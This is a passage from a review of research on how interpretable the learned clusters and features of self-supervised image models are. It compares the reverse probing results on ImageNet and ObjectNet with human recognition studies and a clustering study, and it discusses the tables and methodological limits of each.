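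Laina and colleagues ran a harder test on ObjectNet, a set of photographs made to test image classifiers in more realistic conditions. They kept the clusters and probes from ImageNet and checked whether the probes could still predict each new image's cluster. These probes used only concepts from expert models, because some ObjectNet categories do not exist in ImageNet.

| Model | Top-1 on ImageNet | Top-1 on ObjectNet | NMI on ImageNet | NMI on ObjectNet |
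|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 40.3 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 26.7 |
| MoCHi | 41.0 | 12.6 | 59.9 | 25.7 |
| SwAV | 45.7 | 17.7 | 62.8 | 26.4 |
| OBoW | 46.9 | 12.2 | 64.8 | 27.5 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 47.2 | 19.7 | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| SeLa-v2 | 47.6 | 20.6 | 62.9 | 25.3 |

The researchers conclude that the ranking stays roughly the same except for OBoW. This is true for top-1 accuracy, where OBoW drops to last place, but by NMI, OBoW comes first on ObjectNet and SeLa-v2 last, with only about two points between them.

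Accuracy may have fallen because the experts mislabeled unusual photographs or because the clusters stopped corresponding to the same concepts. The results of Zheltonozhskii and colleagues suggest the second cause. When they used ImageNet clusters to name the categories of ObjectNet images, no network did better than chance, including the supervised ones. A high score on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to how a model groups photographs of a different kind.

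### Which concepts explained the clusters

Laina and colleagues next trained probes on ImageNet's human labels alone, then added one group of expert concepts at a time. The "other" group covers text, sentiment and photographic style. The last two columns come from the ObjectNet test and the main ranking. Combining them with the other columns assumes that the researchers used the same copies of the models throughout.

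| Model | ImageNet labels alone (NMI) | + objects | + scenes | + materials | + textures | + other | Experts alone (NMI) | All concepts (NMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 | +0.2 | – | 55.9 |
| OBoW | 64.7 | +2.8 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 64.8 | 71.5 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | – | 71.5 |

ImageNet labels explained much more about the clusters of recent models than about MoCo-v1's. For MoCo-v1, object concepts from Open Images and COCO predicted the clusters about as well as ImageNet labels did. Those object concepts are coarser (they include "dog" but not a hundred breeds), so MoCo-v1's clusters probably do not follow the finer distinctions. Scenes and materials helped predict MoCo-v1's clusters slightly more than objects did. Textures added a point to MoCo-v1's score and almost nothing to the scores of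 later models.

Adding all five groups of concepts outside ImageNet's list raises MoCo-v3's NMI by 3.8 points, from 67.7 to 71.5, while the gains from adding each group separately total only 1.3 points. Some concepts may help only in combination, as when a scene matters for one kind of object and not for another. Laina and colleagues therefore understate the role of these concepts when they infer from the small gains that MoCo-v3 shares very little information with them.

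The researchers also looked for individual clusters that the extra concepts explained. They trained one probe with ImageNet labels and another with those labels plus a group of other concepts, then searched for pairs of clusters that the second probe confused much less often than the first did. The difference between the two clusters' weights showed which concepts had separated them.

The researchers found MoCo-v2's two French horn clusters through this search. The clusters share one ImageNet label, so the first probe confused them, while the second could use "person", "human hand" and "human face" from the object experts. Two clusters of hockey puck images also differed in whether they showed people and sports equipment. Scene concepts separated flying birds from perched ones, and textures separated cut fruit from whole fruit. Because the researchers chose these pairs for how much the added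 concepts helped, the examples show that such clusters exist but not how common they are.

### Agreement with ImageNet and estimation error

The concept vector includes ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the main experiments use 1,000 clusters. If a network's clusters matched those categories exactly, a single human label would identify each cluster and the score would be 100. If a network grouped images just as sensibly by setting and material, the probe would have to rely on the experts' labels, which are noisier and often less specific, so the network would score lower. The supervised networks benefit most because they trained on the same labels that the probe receives, so their high scores partly measure how well they learned ImageNet's categories.

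On ImageNet images, the expert-only probes from the ObjectNet test did about as well as probes that used only ImageNet labels. They also put the five self-supervised models that appear in both experiments in the same order by NMI: OBoW, DeepCluster-v2, SeLa-v2, SwAV and MoCo-v2. The ranking of these five is therefore not just a by-product of using ImageNet's labels, although the labels do widen the gap between DeepCluster-v2 and MoCo-v2, which is 6.9 points with ImageNet labels alone and 3.1 with the experts alone. The comparison does not include MoCo-v3, which would be the most informative case because its clusters follow ImageNet's categories most closely. The experts are also not fully independent of ImageNet, because many of their object concepts overlap with its categories.

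In the concept-group experiment, adding text, sentiment and style slightly lowered NMI for six of the seven models tested, by as much as 0.45 points for SeLa-v2. Extra concepts cannot reduce the true information about a cluster, but the probe may have overfitted to the extra inputs. NMI also depends only on the probe's first guesses, so it can fall even when the predicted probabilities improve.

Errors of this size matter for the ranking because about a third of the ResNet-50 entries, including DINO, SwAV, InfoMin and Barlow Twins, have an NMI between 68.7 and 69.5. Estimation error could easily explain their order within that range, but it is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap between MoCo-v1 and PCL-v2. The variation across five clusterings is usually 0.1 points or less, but it does not capture errors that recur in every run or the effect of retraining the same network from scratch.

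## Evidence from human tests and other clustering studies

The reverse probing score depends only on labels and clusters, so calling it a measure of interpretability assumes that people would understand the clusters that the labels predict. Two studies with human participants are relevant to that assumption, and a third study examines the clustering step without a probe.

### Recognising clusters from examples or descriptions

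In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi tested people on groups of ImageNet photographs derived from two self-supervised models. For SeLa they used the model's own 3,000 groups, and for MoCo-v1 they ran K-means with 3,000 clusters. Participants saw ten images from a group and two new images, and had to pick the new image that belonged. The share of correct choices is the group's learnability, and guessing gives 50%. To measure describability, they replaced the ten examples with a short description. 25,829 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk answered about 12,000 different questions.

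The researchers sorted the groups by purity, which is 1 when every image in a group has the same ImageNet label and falls as the labels become more mixed. They sampled ten groups from each of seven purity ranges. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for three of these ranges, each based on 600 answers.

| Model | Purity | Examples, random wrong image | Examples, similar wrong image | Human-written description | Automatic description |
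|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| SeLa | 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| SeLa | 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| MoCo-v1 | 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo-v1 | 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 62.5 | 96.5 | 92.7 |
| MoCo-v1 | 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.5 | 97.3 |

For comparison, participants scored 99.0% on 20 real ImageNet categories when they saw examples and 95.6% when they saw only the category's name. Groups with a purity of 0.5–0.6 were almost as easy, so people can recognise groupings that ImageNet's labels describe poorly. For instance, SeLa separated indoor from beach volleyball, which ImageNet doesn't label separately. This supports the later decision to add scenes, materials and other concepts to the reverse probe.

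The similar wrong images came from the group closest to the right one in the model's representation. One peer reviewer of *Quantifying Learnability and Describability* had objected that random wrong images probably made the task much easier, and the harder test supports the objection. The researchers say the harder test is difficult because 3,000 groups are too many for a dataset with 1,000 categories, so neighbouring groups often show the same thing.

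Purity is the study's closest measure to a reverse probing score, but it measures how well clusters predict labels rather than how well labels predict clusters. If a model split its French horn photographs into two clusters at random, both would have a purity of 1, yet a reverse probe could not predict from the label which cluster an image was in. Reverse probing is more like the test with similar wrong images, because it has to distinguish each cluster from its neighbours as well as from unrelated ones. In that test, people were right only 72–75% of the time, even for the purest groups.

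### What the 2022 method gained and lost

The main gain was scale, since the human tests had covered only 70 groups from each of two models. The human tests also sampled clusters by purity, so having more pure clusters did not raise a model's average, and the averages did not describe the whole model. This may be why SeLa and MoCo-v1 scored about equally in the human tests, although SeLa-v1 leads MoCo-v1 by four points of NMI in the reverse probing study.

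Another reviewer of *Quantifying Learnability and Describability* pointed out that lay participants cannot judge groups of similar objects they don't know. A probe given breed labels can evaluate such groups, but it also gives a model a higher score for distinctions that few people could see.

Removing people had another drawback, because a reverse probe gives no credit for a grouping that is missing from its concept list, however obvious the grouping is to a person. In the human study, the least pure groups were often blurry or grainy pictures, and the description "low quality photo" could help participants more than ten examples did. The 2022 concept list includes phrases for blurry and grainy images, but only because the researchers had already noticed such differences.

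The 2022 method also dropped the requirement that a description be short enough to use. Describability measured whether a phrase could teach someone to recognise a group, but Laina and colleagues did not test whether a probe's weights could do the same.

### Human tests of single features

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of how well people understand vision models. It compares six vision transformers, two of which were trained on ImageNet labels. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised successors of DINO, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

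The study tested single features instead of clusters. Individual entries in a model's vectors often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each model. This small network learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector by combining only a few of them, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. For the Base-size models, the autoencoder learned 7,680 features and could use 38 at a time. It worked on the vectors for small image patches rather than one vector for the whole image.

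To choose features that matter, the researchers took 559 ImageNet photographs and found the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction for each. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it responded, and a synthetic image generated to activate it. They then did one of two tasks:

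- **Localizability:** they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is the strongest point on the heatmap.
- **Semanticity:** they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A vision-language model scored how well the description fitted the feature's images (plausibility), and a language model scored how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

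About 440 people took part. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Human labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Human labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
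| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are similar in size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The size of its lead depends on the heatmap method. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

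DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement but the highest confidence. People can evidently feel that they understand a feature when they don't, which is a reason to be careful about judging clusters by whether a few of them seem to make sense.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on image classification, segmentation or the grouping of image regions into objects. For localizability, the rank correlations were −0.48, −0.54 and 0.12, respectively. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish this, since only a very strong correlation would have been significant. Interpretability did correlate with how tightly a feature's response was confined to one part of the image, at 0.91 for localizability and 0.99 for plausibility.

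Other human tests have used a forced choice similar to the 2020 study's. In the version Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021, participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues extended this test to nine models in 2023 and concluded that more capable models were not necessarily more interpretable.

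Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the format. They replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, which should have reduced participants' scores to 50%. Participants still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could rule out the wrong answer from what the unit did not respond to. The ResNet-50 originally looked more interpretable than the transformer (83% against 80%), but the order reverses when each score is compared with this baseline for the same model. The 2020 study did not show participants examples of what the unit failed to respond to, so this shortcut was less available there, though a random wrong image could still be easy to reject.

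### Matching concepts and being understandable

Colin and colleagues also criticise Network Dissection, an automatic measure that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares the image regions where each unit in a network responds with regions that people have labelled with concepts, and ranks networks by how many units match a concept closely enough. Colin and colleagues object that the method can find only concepts in its labelled dataset, examines only individual units, and "conflates concept alignment with interpretability".

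Reverse probing avoids the problem with individual units because it clusters whole vectors. The other two objections apply in full. The method can credit only matches with its 2,343 concept entries, and it counts those matches as interpretability without testing whether anyone understands the clusters.

The evidence behind the last objection is indirect, since Colin and colleagues did not run Network Dissection on their six models. They compared their human scores with other measures of a model's agreement with people. Agreement about which parts of an image matter did not predict interpretability, and neither did agreement on fine distinctions, such as how alike two butterfly species are. Agreement across broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, predicted it on one dataset, with a correlation of 0.84 for localizability. On a second dataset the correlation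 was 0.71 and not significant.

The human results partly support reverse probing. Models that organise images by broad human categories do seem to have more understandable features, which is the assumption behind the score. But with 1,000 clusters and ImageNet's labels among the inputs, a model also scores higher if it separates dog breeds, and there is no sign in the human results that such fine distinctions help people.

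### Clustering without a probe

Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) tested the clustering half of the method much more widely in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*. They used frozen networks trained only on ImageNet, clustered their representations of 26 datasets, and measured the AMI between the clusters and each dataset's human labels. The self-supervised models were MoCo-v3, DINO, VICReg and MAE. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, clustered poorly throughout, and the averages below exclude it.

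On datasets of the same kind as ImageNet, self-supervised models scored 9.8 points lower than supervised ones on average. They also scored lower on altered images of ImageNet's categories (by 7.5 points) and on similar photographs with new categories (by 10.7). On datasets very different from ImageNet, including satellite images, tumour tissue, textures and handwritten digits, they scored 4.1 points higher.

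Another experiment suggests that the labels cause this pattern. When the researchers trained the self-supervised networks further on ImageNet's labels, AMI rose by 11.1 points on familiar data and fell by 5.8 points on the distant datasets.

Lowe and colleagues' ImageNet results also allow a small check on the reverse probing ranking, though neither paper makes it. The table lists their K-means scores next to the AMI from reverse probing. The K-means scores measure how well clusters match ImageNet labels, while the reverse probing scores measure how well a probe's guesses match clusters, so only the order is comparable. The two papers may also have used different copies of the supervised networks.

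| Network | Model | AMI, clusters and ImageNet labels | AMI, reverse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 | 48 | 64.5 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 44 | 61.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 73 | 78.8 |
| ViT-Base | MoCo-v3 | 60 | 73.7 |
| ViT-Base | DINO | 67 | 76.7 |
| ViT-Base | Supervised | 79 | 93.1 |

In both columns, MoCo-v3 is ahead of DINO on ResNet-50 and behind it on ViT-Base. The result does not depend on K-means. Lowe and colleagues used six clustering set-ups, and DINO led by 5 to 8 points on ViT-Base with all six. On ResNet-50, MoCo-v3 led with five and tied with the sixth. This agreement covers only two pairs of models, though, and both studies rely on ImageNet's labels.

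In the same study, the researchers suggest that DINO gains so much on ViT-Base because its training teaches a transformer to attend to the main object, whereas a ResNet-50 has no attention mechanism. When they pasted objects onto backgrounds from random other images instead of images in the same category, AMI fell by 21 points for MoCo-v3's transformer but only 11 for DINO's. They also tested untrained networks, a control that the reverse probing comparison lacked. These networks reached an AMI of only 2 or 3 on ImageNet, so the groupings come from training and not from the architecture alone.

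Their findings give less support for running K-means directly on the features, as Laina and colleagues did after standardizing them. Features from nearly all the trained networks clustered best after a manifold method shortened the vectors. Such methods assume that the vectors lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. UMAP, which worked best, is designed to make each image's vector much shorter while keeping its nearest neighbours the same. Anything from 5 to 200 dimensions worked about equally well. The choice of clustering algorithm mattered less, apart from one that left many images unassigned.

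Running K-means on the full vectors may therefore make the reverse probing score too low, and if it lowers some models' scores more than others, the ranking would change too. However, a score computed after UMAP would partly measure what UMAP had done to the representation. UMAP does not preserve distances, and Lowe and colleagues chose it because the resulting clusters matched human labels better.

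### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

Supervised models do better on familiar images in all three approaches. Labelled concepts predict their clusters better, their clusters match ImageNet's categories better, and people find their features easier to locate and describe. The human result is the most independent of the three because participants never saw ImageNet's labels. But the researchers chose features for their importance in predicting those labels, on the photographs that the supervised models had learned to classify. Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to how foundation models are trained, but this overlap with the supervised models' training could account for some of it.

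The studies' findings appear to conflict on whether interpretability rises with capability. The reverse probing score correlates strongly with linear accuracy, while Colin and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues found no such relationship in their human tests. The range of models tested may explain part of the conflict. The reverse probing correlation depends on including weak early models and disappears among the strongest ones, and Colin and colleagues tested only strong models. Both results would follow if interpretability improved as models advanced beyond the early methods and then stopped correlating with performance.

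It is hard to conclude more than this because the studies measure different things. A reverse probe assigns a whole image to one of 1,000 clusters, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find dozens of features in a single patch. Anyone might recognize a cluster of beach photographs even if the features that produce it are obscure. The self-supervised models also differ, since the reverse probing study tested the original DINO and Colin and colleagues tested its two successors. Lowe and colleagues left out DINOv2 because its training data included images similar in kind to those in all the commonly used test datasets, so none of those datasets would have tested it on unfamiliar kinds of images.

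A brief literature search found no study that applies reverse probing to DINOv2, DINOv3 or later models, and none that compares its scores with how well people understand the same clusters.
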